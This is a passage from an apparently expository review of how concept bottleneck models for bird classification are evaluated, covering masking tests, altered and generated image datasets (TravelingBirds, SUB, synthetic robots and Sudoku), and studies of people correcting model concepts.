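Saralajew and colleagues then ran their own version, blurring the relevant part instead of blacking it out and including only concepts that were present. The table gives the average drop in concept score. I calculated the two control columns from the differences they report.

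| Model | Own part | Unrelated part | Random patch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CEM, scores from 0 to 1 | 0.034 | 0.031 | 0.017 |
| Small-patch model, scores from −1 to 1 | 0.437 | 0.284 | 0.082 |

The two rows use different scales and different photographs, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. For the CEM, blurring a body part matters more than blurring a random patch, but which part is blurred makes almost no difference. The small-patch model is more selective. Its results also confirm the head finding, since its scores for head concepts fell by 0.755 when the head was blurred, while its scores for other concepts fell by only 0.135 when their own parts were blurred.

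Saturation could partly explain the CEM's low figures. If the raw score behind a probability falls from 6 to 4, the probability falls only from 0.998 to 0.982. But saturation affects the control masks too, so it doesn't readily explain why masking the correct part has nearly the same effect as masking an unrelated one.

Blurring the relevant part also changed the CEM's species prediction in 19.4% of cases. A CEM's prediction can change while its concept scores barely change, because its label predictor uses the concept vectors. Someone reading the scores would then see no reason for the new prediction. The 19.4% has no control figure, so some of those changes may be due to blurring in general.

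Training can make concept scores more selective. Yan and colleagues used annotated regions to reward evidence inside the right part. They also trained the model on damaged photographs, rewarding it when the concept's score fell more for damage to the concept's own part than for damage to another part of similar size. On six datasets, including CUB, their model beat the best of twelve others on Huang's score by 8.6–42.2 points. A large gain is unsurprising, because this training directly rewards what Huang's score measures. But the model stayed ahead when only 5% of the training images had concept labels and regions, which shows that a modest number of part annotations can help considerably.

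### Adding the problems together

Alshami and colleagues combine grounding with two of their other measures into a single intervention risk:

IR = CTL + (1 − EPG) + (1 − Purity).

Here CTL measures leakage, and purity measures how well true and predicted concepts match one to one. The total runs from 0 to 3, and lower is better. Alshami and colleagues call the total a heuristic that doesn't replace its components. They defend equal weights as a transparent default because every term lies between 0 and 1. They suggest that users with a particular application set their own weights before testing.

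The terms are weighted equally, but those that vary more have more influence. CTL is practically zero for hard models on birds, so it can't affect how they rank. Purity has a ceiling well below 1 that depends on the dataset. The grounding term depends on which saliency map is used. It gives the CEM an advantage over the soft CBM of 0.12 with Grad-CAM but only 0.02 with Guided Grad-CAM.

A hard model that recognised the species from the head and looked up that species' other concepts would have a CTL near zero and high purity. If the annotated region is the whole bird, it could score well on grounding too. It would then get a low risk score, even though correcting its "wing" concept would have nothing to do with the evidence it used. The formula also contains no intervention results, so the score measures less than its name suggests. I would look at the three components separately and test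 interventions directly.

### Would a person do the same?

A birdwatcher who recognises a mallard on a pond knows that its legs are orange without seeing them. It seems harsh to fault a model for the same inference, especially when its training labels require it. Raman and colleagues accept that such correlations can make concept predictions accurate, but object that the predictions then no longer separate the concepts from the label and become less robust to irrelevant changes in the image.

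Whether this is a fault depends on what the concept is for. If the task is to describe the bird, inferring the colour of hidden legs is useful, ideally with a note that they are not visible. If the concept is supposed to be evidence for the species, the inference is circular. "It is a mallard because it has orange legs" explains nothing if the model inferred the leg colour from the species. This also hides mistakes, because a model that misidentifies the bird will report attributes that agree with its error, and a user will see several concepts that appear to support the wrong answer.

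The case against the model is stronger when the part is visible. A birdwatcher may guess the colour of a hidden wing, but will notice if a visible wing is the wrong colour for the species. The small-patch results are troubling because they include only visible parts, and the model still used the head.

Removal tests are harder to interpret, because blurring a wing turns a visible part into a hidden one. A person shown a crow with a blurred wing would still answer "black", even if they had relied on the wing in the original photograph. A small fall in the score therefore shows that the wing wasn't necessary for the answer, but not whether the model used it when it was visible. A more decisive test would keep the wing visible and change its colour, so that the wing and the rest of the bird pointed to different answers.

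## Altered photographs and generated datasets

Class-level labels assign the same attributes to every bird of a species, but an altered photograph can show a bird with an attribute its species lacks. If someone edits a photograph of a crow to make its wing white, a model whose prediction is based on the wing should predict "white", while one that classifies the bird as a crow and infers the usual wing colour should still predict "black".

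### New backgrounds

Koh and colleagues made the TravelingBirds dataset by cutting each bird out of its CUB photograph and pasting it onto a scene from Places, a collection of photographs sorted by type of location. They paired each species with a randomly chosen type of place in the training images, then shuffled the pairings in the test images. Robins, for example, might appear against the sky in training and on grassy plains in the test, so a model that has learned to associate sky with robins will make mistakes.

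| Model | Species error, original photographs | Species error, TravelingBirds | Concept error, original photographs | Concept error, TravelingBirds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 62.7% | – | – |
| Joint | 19.9% | 48.2% | 3.1% | 6.9% |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 49.6% | 3.4% | 7.2% |
| Independent | 24.0% | 48.2% | 3.4% | 7.2% |

The bottleneck models did better because many species share each concept. Each species appears against only one type of background during training, but "black wing" appears against many, so no single background predicts it. Even so, the bottleneck models made at least twice as many species errors as they did on the original photographs.

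TravelingBirds doesn't test for lookup, because a robin in a coffee shop still has all the usual attributes of a robin. Under the lookup formula from the label audit, the joint model's results on TravelingBirds match those of a pure lookup model whose wrong guesses share about 86% of their concept labels with the right species, compared with about 85% on the original photographs. A lookup model could therefore explain both results equally well. The wrong guesses also seem to have resembled the bird, because two species chosen at random would share only about 70% of their labels.

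Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment and warn that the benefit depends on which concepts the model uses and on what changes between training and testing. They don't expect an arbitrary list of concepts to make a model more robust.

Later work supports the warning. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) used Waterbirds, a similar dataset with two classes (water birds and land birds) and two kinds of background. Concept-based models relied on background concepts when the concept list included them. Retraining with only bird-related concepts improved results for the hardest combinations of bird and background by 6–13 points. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) tested controlled geometric and semantic changes on CUB and found that a bottleneck changed where and how a classifier was sensitive but didn't consistently make it more robust.

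### Birds with one substituted attribute

*SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) is a dataset of 38,400 generated images covering 33 CUB species. Each image shows a bird with one attribute replaced, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown instead of a blue one.

Simply asking an image generator for this bird often produces an ordinary blue jay. Generators of this kind start from random noise and remove it step by step, and Bader and colleagues modified the process as follows:

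1. Start two images from the same noise. One prompt asks for a blue jay with a yellow crown, and the other asks for any bird with a yellow crown, which the generator can draw easily.
2. At each step, compare the noise that the generator proposes to remove from each image. Where the two proposals are similar, use their average for both images. Where they differ, keep them separate.
3. Loosen this link as the images take shape, so that they finish independently.
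4. Discard the second image.

For bill shapes and feather patterns, the second prompt names a suitable species, such as the brown thrasher for a spotted breast.

Bader and colleagues kept about one in twenty of the images they generated. They first generated 20 images of every CUB species and kept the 33 species that a separate bird classifier always recognised. They also chose 45 attributes that an image question-answering model could identify with at least 90% accuracy on CUB. They then generated 500 images for each of 1,485 combinations of species and attribute, discarded those in which the question-answering model didn't detect the new attribute, and kept the 50 with the highest confidence scores for each combination. Finally, four volunteers checked samples, and the researchers removed unreliable attributes and birds that had changed too much in other ways. This left 768 combinations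 covering 32 attributes.

SUB has two scores:

- S⁺ is the share of images in which the model marks the new attribute as present (the yellow crown).
- S⁻ is the share in which it marks the old attribute as absent (the blue crown).

Only 17 of the 32 new attributes are among the 112 concepts that bird models normally use, so S⁺ covers those 17. The table's last column, the average of the two scores, isn't in the paper.

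| Model | S⁺ | S⁻ | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent CBM, class-level labels | 40.8% | 51.6% | 46% |
| Joint CBM, class-level labels | 34.3% | 54.0% | 44% |
| Independent CBM, per-image labels | 32.8% | 73.6% | 53% |
| Joint CBM, per-image labels | 27.1% | 67.1% | 47% |
| CBM with a separate network for each concept | 0.4% | 100% | 50% |
| CEM | 45.7% | 87.2% | 66% |
| Volunteers | 94.0% | 96.8% | 95% |

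The CEM had the highest detection score of any concept-based model in the paper, at 45.7%. Alshami and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with their six models, which scored 28% to 34% on detection and dropped the old attribute in 50–61% of the images.

For each image, the volunteers chose from all the options in a group, such as every crown colour, and their choices matched the intended attribute 94.0% of the time. This shows that people can see the new attributes. The filters had already removed the unclear images, so the figure is a poor measure of how well people describe birds in general. But the models were tested on images from the same filtered set, which makes their low scores more striking.

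In the same row as the volunteers' scores, the paper gives "human" figures for the original CUB photographs, 79.4% for the attributes used in SUB and 82.5% for all the concepts. Unlike the volunteers' scores, these figures measure how often the crowdworkers' per-image labels agree with the majority for the species. The gap between 94.0% and 79.4% therefore doesn't show that people recognise attributes better in generated images than in photographs. The 82.5% is essentially the agreement rate of about 82% that Saralajew and colleagues found.

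### What counts as chance

Bader and colleagues and Alshami and colleagues both describe the detection scores as below chance, meaning 50%. That is the right benchmark for a guesser who tosses a coin for every concept, but about 80% of the class-level labels are "absent". A guesser who used only that fact and answered "present" 20% of the time would have an S⁺ of 20% and an S⁻ of 80%.

More generally, suppose a guesser never looks at the image and answers "present" with probability q. Then

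S⁺ = q and S⁻ = 1 − q, so (S⁺ + S⁻) / 2 = 50%.

The average is therefore more informative than either score alone. In practice, a guesser's average is only approximately 50%, because it may answer "present" more often for some concepts than for others. A perfect detector would average 100%. A model that always recognised the original species and copied its labels would average 0%, because it would miss every new attribute and report every old one.

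CBMs trained on the crowdworkers' confidence ratings detected the new attribute in only 6–13% of the images, but they no longer detected the old one in 92–94%. The two rates average 49–53%, so the models seem mainly to have been biased against predicting "present".

The two CBMs trained on ordinary class-level labels averaged 44% and 46%, and all six models in the 2026 test averaged 41–46%. These models predicted the removed attribute more often than the visible one. The independent CBM, for instance, predicted the old attribute in 48.4% of the images and the new one in 40.8%. One would expect this if the species influences the concept scores, and it is better evidence of that influence than an S⁺ below 50%.

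The averages don't show how often a model uses lookup. A model that read the attribute from half of the images and copied the species' row for the other half would average 50%, the same as random guessing. A lookup model would also score well above 0% if it mistook the altered bird for another species. Bader and colleagues show a case in which a CBM predicted exactly the blue jay's row for a bird with a yellow crown. Counting such exact matches across the dataset would give more direct evidence of lookup.

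The exception is the CEM, whose average of 66% means that it predicted the new attribute much more often than the old one. Yet its accuracy on ordinary CUB concepts was only 81.3%, about what a model would get by always predicting "absent". The CEM that Alshami and colleagues trained had a concept accuracy of 96% on ordinary photographs, but averaged only 42% on SUB. A model that learns the species' labels more thoroughly may do worse when a bird departs from them, but two separately trained models are too few to tell.

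Bader and colleagues also tested vision-language models, which had to choose one option from each attribute group or "none". This format avoids the problem of models that tend not to answer "present". The models picked the new attribute in 39–47% of the images, compared with 9.3% expected from random choices, but did so about half as often as people. They still picked the old attribute in 18–27% of the images, two to three times as often as random guessing would. The models detect much of the change, but learned associations with the species still seem to bias some answers toward the original attribute.

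### Whether unnatural birds are a fair test

A concept called "yellow crown" is supposed to mean that the crown is yellow, so a bird classifier that uses it should recognise a yellow crown even on a blue jay, though no real blue jay has one. A user who asks what would happen if the crown were yellow relies on that meaning, as does someone reading an explanation for a juvenile or an unusually pale bird. The volunteers had no trouble with such strange combinations. If the only goal is to name the species, it is unfair to penalise the classifier for missing an impossible crown, and ignoring the crown might even help.

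A stronger objection is that the generated images differ from CUB photographs in more than the substituted attribute. They may also have unusual textures or lighting that disturb a concept network. Bader and colleagues compare their results with real, unaltered photographs, so the comparison changes both the attribute and whether the image is real or generated. Generated images of the same species without a substitution would be a better control. The species filter offers some reassurance, because a separate classifier recognised all 20 of the unaltered images it was given of each chosen species, but this doesn't show that the concept networks could detect the attributes in those images.

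The substitutions also made some birds hard to recognise as their original species. For 27 of the 33 species, volunteers recognised the original in more than half of the images they checked, but only ten species exceeded 90%. Bader and colleagues argue that this is acceptable as long as the new attribute is visible, since the purpose is to show familiar attributes in unfamiliar combinations. That is reasonable for measuring detection, but it is a problem for inferring lookup, because a model can't base its answer on the original species if the image no longer shows it.

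*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) notes that SUB also doesn't show the same bird before and after a change. The paper therefore introduces synCUB, which uses the same species and attributes as SUB but creates each pair by editing an existing image, keeping the bird's identity, pose and background. synCUB is meant to test sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's internal values into separate features, but its pairs would also suit concept-based models.

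Comparing a photograph with its edited version also gives more information than a yes-or-no test. Suppose a model's "yellow crown" score rises from 0.05 to 0.45 after the edit. SUB would count this as a failure because 0.45 is still below the 0.5 cutoff for "present", but the rise shows that the score responds strongly to the crown. If the score stays at 0.05, the model has not responded to a change that a person can see.

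### Robots with a known rule

Even in altered photographs, no exact rule links a bird's attributes to its species. Skirzyński and colleagues, whose census of papers showed how heavily the field relies on CUB, built two artificial benchmarks by starting with such a rule and generating the images from it.

The first uses cartoon robots of two types, Glorps and Drents. Nine body parts, each with two basic forms, describe a robot. Feet and hands come in several further shapes, which makes 7,680 different robots. Each part that is present contributes to a score:

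score = 6 × (closed mouth + round body + round head + antennae + triangular ears) + 8 × (pointy feet) − 3 × (knees) − 2 × (elbows) − 16.5.

The probability that the robot is a Glorp is σ(4.2 × score), where σ is the sigmoid function. For example, a robot with a closed mouth, a round body, pointy feet and knees scores 0.5 and has an 89% chance of being a Glorp. Adding elbows lowers the score to −1.5, so it is almost certainly a Drent. Anyone who knew every part and the rule could classify 99% of robots correctly.

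Researchers can change the rule, how often each part appears, the resolution, and the share of wrong or missing concept labels. They can also replace the images with text descriptions or tables of the true concepts. Using a table removes all mistakes in concept detection, so any remaining errors must come from elsewhere.

The benchmark measures whether corrections make a concept-based model more useful than an ordinary network:

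Gain = accuracy of the concept-based model after corrections − accuracy of the ordinary network.

This is a stricter standard than asking whether corrections improve the concept-based model itself.

In one demonstration, Skirzyński and colleagues trained models on robots with six of the ten foot shapes and tested them on all ten. One CBM had the concept "pointy feet", which the rule uses. Another instead had a separate concept for each of the six foot shapes in the training data, as if annotators had listed what they saw. The ordinary network was right 88% of the time.

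| Concept list | Before corrections | Up to one concept corrected | All concepts corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concepts from the rule | 84.5% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Foot shapes seen in training | 77.6% | 83.5% | 85.7% |

These corrections used the true concept values, and a selection rule limited them to robots for which a correction seemed likely to change the answer. The Gain was a little over four points with the right concepts but about minus two with the foot-shape list, even after every available correction. This is because 40% of the test robots have unfamiliar feet, for which all six foot concepts are correctly marked "absent", so no correction can indicate that those feet are pointy. It would be much harder to trace a failure to one missing concept on birds, because nobody knows the complete list of concepts.

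Skirzyński and colleagues also probed the concept vectors of a CEM trained on the foot-shape list. A probe trained on robots with unfamiliar feet was more than 99% accurate at predicting whether the feet were pointy. When they trained the probe on familiar feet and tested it on unfamiliar ones, its accuracy ranged from 30% to 90% across four runs. The vectors contained the missing information, but not in a form that a predictor trained on familiar feet could reliably use. Likewise, if a probe can predict a feature from a bird model's vectors, that is weak evidence that the model uses the feature.

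A second demonstration separates the effect of a correction's content from the effect of replacing a score at all. The researchers replaced some of a model's graded scores with its own rounded answers, so no concept switched between yes and no. For the CBM with the rule's concepts, this had no effect on accuracy, while the true answers improved it by 25.4 points among the robots selected for correction. For a CBM with concepts written by a language model, both the rounded answers and the true ones lowered accuracy by 7.8 points. The drop therefore came from losing the original graded scores. Skirzyński and colleagues attribute it to leakage, but part of it may come from the replacement values, since they set each score to the 5th or 95th percentile of its training scores. Researchers could easily add this control to any intervention experiment on birds.

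Results on the robots also show that a corrector's average accuracy can be misleading. A simulated expert and a language model each answered about 80% of the concept questions correctly, but the expert's corrections achieved 42% of the improvement possible with perfect answers, and the language model's only 11%. The difference came almost entirely from knees, which the CBM detected no better than chance and which most often needed correction. The expert answered 80% of the knee questions correctly, while the language model answered only half correctly. When the researchers swapped only the answers about knees, the two results reversed.

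### Sudoku and the work a model saves

In the second benchmark, models classify completed Sudoku boards as valid or invalid. There are 27 concepts, one for each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine blocks. A concept is true if its row, column or block contains every digit exactly once, and the board is valid only if all 27 are true. Skirzyński and colleagues generated 1,000 boards with handwritten digits and small pencil marks in some cells. Half of the boards are valid.

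A model may leave a board to a person when it is unsure. The researchers set its confidence threshold so that it should be right on 99% of the boards it does label. A person can then check a few concepts instead of the whole board, and the model tries again. The measure is

WorkSaved = share of boards the model labels − average share of concepts a person checks per board.

For example, suppose a model labels 60 of 100 boards on its own. A person checks three of the 27 concepts on each of the other 40, which lets the model label 15 more. The model labels 75% of the boards in total, the person makes 0.4 × 3/27, or about 4%, of all possible concept checks, and WorkSaved is about 71%.

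With clear digits, the CBM saved 79.8% of the work without any help, while the ordinary network saved only 2.6%. Skirzyński and colleagues suggest that the CBM benefits from learning to check each constraint separately from the rule that combines them. But the CBM also received 27 concept labels for every training board, and its concept network was designed to group the cells by row, column and block. The ordinary network used general-purpose image layers and had to learn those groups. The gap is therefore not a fair estimate of the bottleneck's own effect.

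Lowering the resolution reduced the CBM's WorkSaved without checks to 58.8%. Its concept accuracy fell from 97.5% to 92.3%, but the share of boards with at least one wrong concept rose from 25% to 59%. If concept errors were independent, these shares would be about 50% and 88%. The actual shares are lower because errors cluster, partly as a result of one misread digit affecting a row, a column and a block. Average concept accuracy is likewise not enough to work out how many birds a model describes without a mistake.

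Checking more concepts didn't always save more work. With clear digits, the CBM saved 81.9% of the work when people checked up to three concepts per uncertain board, but only 74.5% when they could check all of them, although the second figure varied widely between runs. Even with every concept correct, 42% of the uncertain boards remained uncertain. The final layer gave boards with two broken constraints an average 0.89 probability of being valid, although a single broken constraint makes a board invalid. Because the rule is exact, this fault must lie in the final layer, not in the concept labels or their detection.

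### How far the findings carry over to photographs

The robot and Sudoku datasets remove most of what makes the bird labels hard to interpret. Their concept labels are exact unless the researcher adds errors, and no legs are hidden under water. But a robot's type doesn't determine its parts, since Glorps come in thousands of combinations, so a model can't infer a robot's ears from recognising it as a Glorp. The published robot set-up therefore can't be used to test whether a bird model's wing concept depends on the wing.

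Researchers could use the generator to build a closer equivalent of SUB. They could train a model only on robots whose antennae always come with triangular ears, then test it on robots that have only one of the two. Unlike with SUB, they would know exactly what else had changed in each image.

Skirzyński and colleagues say their benchmarks are for diagnosing models, not ranking them. They expect a finding to transfer when the real task shares the mechanism behind it, and warn that the accuracies and savings may be too optimistic for real data. By that reasoning, the result about missing concepts should apply to birds, because no correction can supply an attribute that isn't on the list. The Sudoku results should apply to tasks where every condition must hold, such as checking that a form is complete. Bird identification is less strict, since several correct attributes can often make up for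 a wrong one.

They also ran a small check with two CBMs on photographs of 25 CUB species, using the original per-image labels for all 312 attributes. One CBM learned from those labels, and the other was a label-free CBM, which gets its concept scores from a vision-language model.

| CBM | Before corrections | Up to 10 concepts corrected | All concepts corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on human labels | 39.6% | 42.5% | 70.6% |
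| Label-free | 84.8% | 83.3% | 44.5% |

The effects go in the same direction as on the robots, where corrections helped models trained on human-style labels and harmed models trained on automated ones. But the check used a single training run, and the effect sizes are very different. Correcting at most one concept achieved almost the whole improvement on robots when the list contained the right concepts, while correcting up to ten on birds gained about 3 points of a possible 31.

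## Studies with people: can they supply and use these concepts?

Nearly every correction described so far came from a program that had access to the correct answers. People misread photographs, hesitate, and often don't bother to correct anything. The few studies with real participants suggest that people can use a short list of clearly visible concepts but gain much less from corrections than the simulations imply.

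### Questions that only an answer key can answer

A model can save a person time by asking only about the concepts that matter. Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, give every concept that the person hasn't yet supplied a score:

score = α × uncertainty + β × importance − γ × cost.

Uncertainty is the entropy of the model's prediction for a concept. Importance is the expected change in the probability of the currently predicted species once the concept is known. The score can also account for the effort of getting an answer, such as a radiologist's time. The model queries the highest-scoring concept, updates its prediction and repeats. On birds and two sets of x-rays, five queries chosen this way improved performance by 5–10% over competing methods.

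Chauhan and colleagues state that they ran no experiments with people; the dataset's labels supplied the answers. For one bird, the model selected questions about the colour under the tail, which was in shadow, and the shape of the wings, which were folded. The researchers present this as a strength, because a fixed order of questions would have wasted effort on the bill and wing colour, which the model could identify from the photograph. But a person looking at the same photograph can't see under the tail either, so to answer they would need another view of the bird or would have to know the species already.

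### How many concepts people can recognise

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested 125 people on photographs of scenes such as bedrooms. Participants ticked the concepts they saw in each of ten images, and the interface calculated scores for four possible scenes from their ticks. Participants then guessed which scene the model had chosen. One group saw example images instead of concepts.

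| Explanation | Present concepts recognised | Median time per image | Model's answer predicted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last column shows how often a participant's ticks gave the highest score to the scene that the model had chosen. The researchers included only images for which the true concepts give that scene the highest score, so ticking exactly those concepts would have scored 100%. Participants scored about 36 points lower. The small differences within the column mean little, because individual scores varied widely.

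Given a choice of explanation lengths, 82% of participants preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% preferred 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore recommend a limit of 32. This limit mostly reflects preference, since participants' recognition of concepts had already fallen by more than ten points between 8 and 16. Bird models typically use 112 concepts, although a person can supply the values of several at once by naming one colour.

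Results from studies of scenes may also not apply to birds. Volunteers recognised 94% of the substituted attributes in generated bird images, but the researchers had filtered those images for clarity, and CUB's crowdworkers made many mistakes on ordinary photographs.

Ramaswamy and colleagues found that bird concepts are hard for models too. They measured average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks the images with a concept above those without it. To compare concepts with species fairly, they adjusted the figures as if every concept appeared in one photograph in 200, as a single species does. The median average precision was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species.

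The concept figure makes the classifiers look worse than they are, because black wings are so rare. A detector that finds half of them and wrongly reports one on 10% of the other birds has a precision of only about 2.5%. The concept classifiers also used features from a general-purpose network, while the species figure came from a model trained for the task. Even so, if species are easier to learn than wing colours, a network may well learn to recognise the species first and infer the wing colour from it.

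### When the answer is "probably"

Collins and colleagues relabelled part of CUB with a finer measure of doubt to create CUB-S. 89 people each described two birds on all 28 attribute groups, giving 4,984 descriptions. They gave each plausible option a percentage instead of picking one option and a certainty word. About half of the photographs were ones that CBMs and CEMs had got wrong.

The percentages people gave were too extreme. Options they rated unlikely were right more often than they estimated, and options they rated likely were right less often. Collins and colleagues judged the answers against the usual attributes of each species, so some apparent errors may be accurate descriptions of birds that are unusual for their species. They also found real mistakes when they checked by hand.

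An invented example shows what a model has to do with such an answer. Suppose the final layer separates species A from species B by bill shape:

s = 3 × (dagger) − 2 × (pointed) − 3 × (rounded) − 3 × (hooked),

and the answer is A if s is above zero. The bird is an A with a dagger-shaped bill.

| What the person means | Dagger | Pointed | Rounded | Hooked | s | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
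| Definitely dagger | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | A |
| Probably dagger (70%), otherwise pointed | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | A |
| Probably dagger (80%), could be anything | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | A |
| Probably dagger (70%), could be anything | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.3 | B |
| Definitely pointed (a mistake) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 | B |

The three middle rows are different readings of "probably dagger". In the fourth row, a person who favours the right bill shape pushes the model to the wrong species. The values in that row add up to 1.6, which makes no sense for a bill with one shape, but a model that treats each option as a separate yes-or-no concept accepts them. A hard CBM would round all three middle rows to "dagger" and lose the person's uncertainty.

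Collins and colleagues tested these readings on CEMs, using the certainty ratings from the original CUB. The results depended on both the number they assigned to "probably" and how they distributed the remaining probability. Spreading it over every option was particularly harmful. The percentages in CUB-S avoid this guesswork, but the models still had difficulty using them. Some answers corrected the predicted species, while others made a correct prediction wrong. Training on uncertain labels recovered part of the lost performance.

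They found the same pattern on UMNIST, their digit-addition dataset. Models trained on labels with no uncertainty gained much less from uncertain corrections. Moderate uncertainty in training helped, but too much was harmful. In the digit experiment, a program rather than people supplied the uncertainty, and it applied the same level to every concept, whereas a real person may be certain about a bird's bill and have no idea about its tail.

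People can also be confidently wrong. Skirzyński and colleagues simulated an expert who answers each question about their cartoon robots correctly 80% of the time. With the right list of concepts, the CBM's accuracy rose from 84.5% to 88.6% when the expert could correct one concept per robot, but fell to 86.6% with up to three corrections and 86.0% with no limit. Each extra question gives a fallible expert another chance to replace a right value with a wrong one. With perfect answers, accuracy stayed at about 92%. When the fallible expert was allowed more than one correction, the CBM was less accurate than the ordinary network, which scored 88% without help.

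### Whether concepts help people decide

In all these experiments, the model makes the final classification. Bogani and colleagues instead asked 342 people to each sort ten photographs into two sparrow species, Le Conte's and Savannah, with one of four levels of help. The model classified eight of each participant's ten photographs correctly.

| Help from the model | Participants' accuracy | Accuracy when the model was right |
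| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 73% | 74% |
| Species only | 79% | 85% |
| Species and six concepts | 82% | 90% |
| Species and six concepts that people could change | 83% | 89% |

Both groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people working alone, but neither did significantly better than people who saw only the predicted species. No kind of help made a significant difference on the photographs that the model got wrong, although catching the model's mistakes is one of the main reasons to show people its concepts.

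Participants used the corrections sensibly, changing 33% of the concepts that the model had wrong and only 5% of those it had right. But 30 of the 86 people who could make changes never did. Without those 30, the group's accuracy rises to 86%, which is only just significantly higher than when people saw the species alone (p = 0.049).

This comparison favours the concepts, because it removes the least active people from one group and keeps everyone in the other. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge the problem but reply that the same exclusion made no such difference in their other study, in which 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent. This is somewhat reassuring, but motivation could matter more in an unfamiliar bird task than in judging emails.

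The email study also suggests that the kind of concept matters. Its concepts, such as "time pressure", were more subjective than the bird attributes, and people who could see or change them were no more accurate overall than people who saw only the model's prediction. In the bird study, the researchers chose photographs in which all six attributes were visible, and they checked the labels by hand. Most of CUB is much messier, so the bird result shows only what people can do with clean concepts.

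Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, found even less benefit from corrections. Twelve doctors and trainees with dermatology expertise each diagnosed ten skin images, and 104 other people played blackjack with advice from a CBM. Doctors who changed concepts were right 78.6% of the time, against 78.0% for those who didn't. Blackjack players did better when they could see concepts, but changing the concepts brought no significant further gain. The doctors' changes generally maintained or improved the concepts' accuracy, yet the model's diagnoses mostly didn't improve, unlike in simulations where the corrections come from an answer key.

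The doctors agreed with the model's first diagnosis on 82% of the images where they changed nothing and on 66% of those where they changed a concept. The model was right about 70% of the images, so Furby and colleagues conclude that corrections help people trust it to the right degree. But the doctors may have changed concepts when they already disagreed, and agreeing 66% of the time doesn't mean they agreed when the model was right. The study was also small. Bogani and colleagues point out that the blackjack groups had only 13 people each and that participants had to use sliders to change concepts that are either true or false.

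Some participants may fail because they don't know the vocabulary. *Direct Preference Optimization for Adaptive Concept-based Explanations* (2025) describes a bird study that addresses this by teaching people the key features of five species, then requiring them to pass quizzes before the test.

### The case against a fixed list of concepts

A list of concepts that people understand can still be a poor account of the model. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same scene classifier twice, using concepts from a different annotated dataset each time. The main concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with the first dataset, but plaything and road with the second. Only the available concepts and the images used to fit the explanation had changed.

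Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) argue in *FaCT* that a predefined set of concepts prevents a method from faithfully describing what a model uses. Scoring a model by its agreement with such a list rewards it for resembling the annotators. Their model, FaCT, learns concepts without labels, using a sparse autoencoder inside the network, and is designed so that the concepts' contributions add up exactly to the score for each class. When they trained it on CUB, they found concepts for heads, beaks and legs, but also for branches and water. None of the 112 standard bird concepts covers water, so they could not be used to show that a model relies on the water behind a duck.

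Concept accuracy can't be measured without labels, so they use a consistency measure called the C²-score. Like the semantic coherence measure in CBM-Bench, it tests whether a concept highlights similar-looking things in different images. It gives more weight to images that activate the concept strongly, and subtracts the score of a "concept" that highlights random regions.

The researchers checked the score against ratings from 38 volunteers, who had scored concepts from 1 to 5 for how interpretable they were. The score's ranking of the concepts correlated positively with every volunteer's ranking, above 0.4 for 33 of them and above 0.7 for 20. On CUB, FaCT's concepts scored 0.58 in the network's last block, compared with 0.32 for the original network's units, and the model lost less than one percentage point of accuracy.

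Neither the score nor the volunteer study measured faithfulness. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested it separately, on everyday images, by deleting concepts in order of their stated contribution. The model's score fell faster than when they ordered the deletions by other measures of importance. Part of the drop came from a few concepts that were active in every image, which they suspect are just average features. An exact account of a model can therefore include concepts that mean nothing to a person.

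Defenders of fixed lists can reply that without shared names, a user has nothing to correct. A birdwatcher can look at a sparrow and decide whether it has a "striped chest". An unnamed concept comes only with example images, so the birdwatcher first has to guess what they have in common. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes a study in which 72 people looked for the odd one out among five images and came up with their own names for groups of images. In one example, the odd image is the only bird and also the only animal with a black coat. Two people could both choose it with different concepts in mind, and would then disagree about which other images have the concept.

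Adding names afterwards only partly solves this. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues matched their concepts to common English words with an automatic tool and picked the best of its top three suggestions. This method gave the name "flexible" to a concept that responded to athletes' limbs. A user who saw a stiff-looking player might then switch the concept off, even though it had correctly detected an arm.

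### Helpful but unfaithful explanations

People's ratings are a poor guide to whether an explanation is true. Furby and colleagues asked the blackjack players to rate the explanations they had received, on a scale with a maximum of 1. Players who saw only an accurate model's suggested moves, with no concepts, gave an average rating of 0.74. The groups that saw concepts averaged 0.74 to 0.78.

Measuring people's accuracy doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose someone secretly replaced the concept detectors in the sparrow study with a program that used only each bird's head but gave the same six outputs for every photograph. Participants would see the same concepts, and their corrections would have the same effect because the final layer is unchanged. They would be just as accurate as before, even though the "striped chest" output no longer depended on the chest.

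On other photographs, such a program could even be more convincing than a detector that identifies attributes from the image, because attributes filled in from the wrong species would all support the mistake. A detector that used the image of the chest might report something that didn't fit the predicted species, which would give the user a reason to doubt the prediction.
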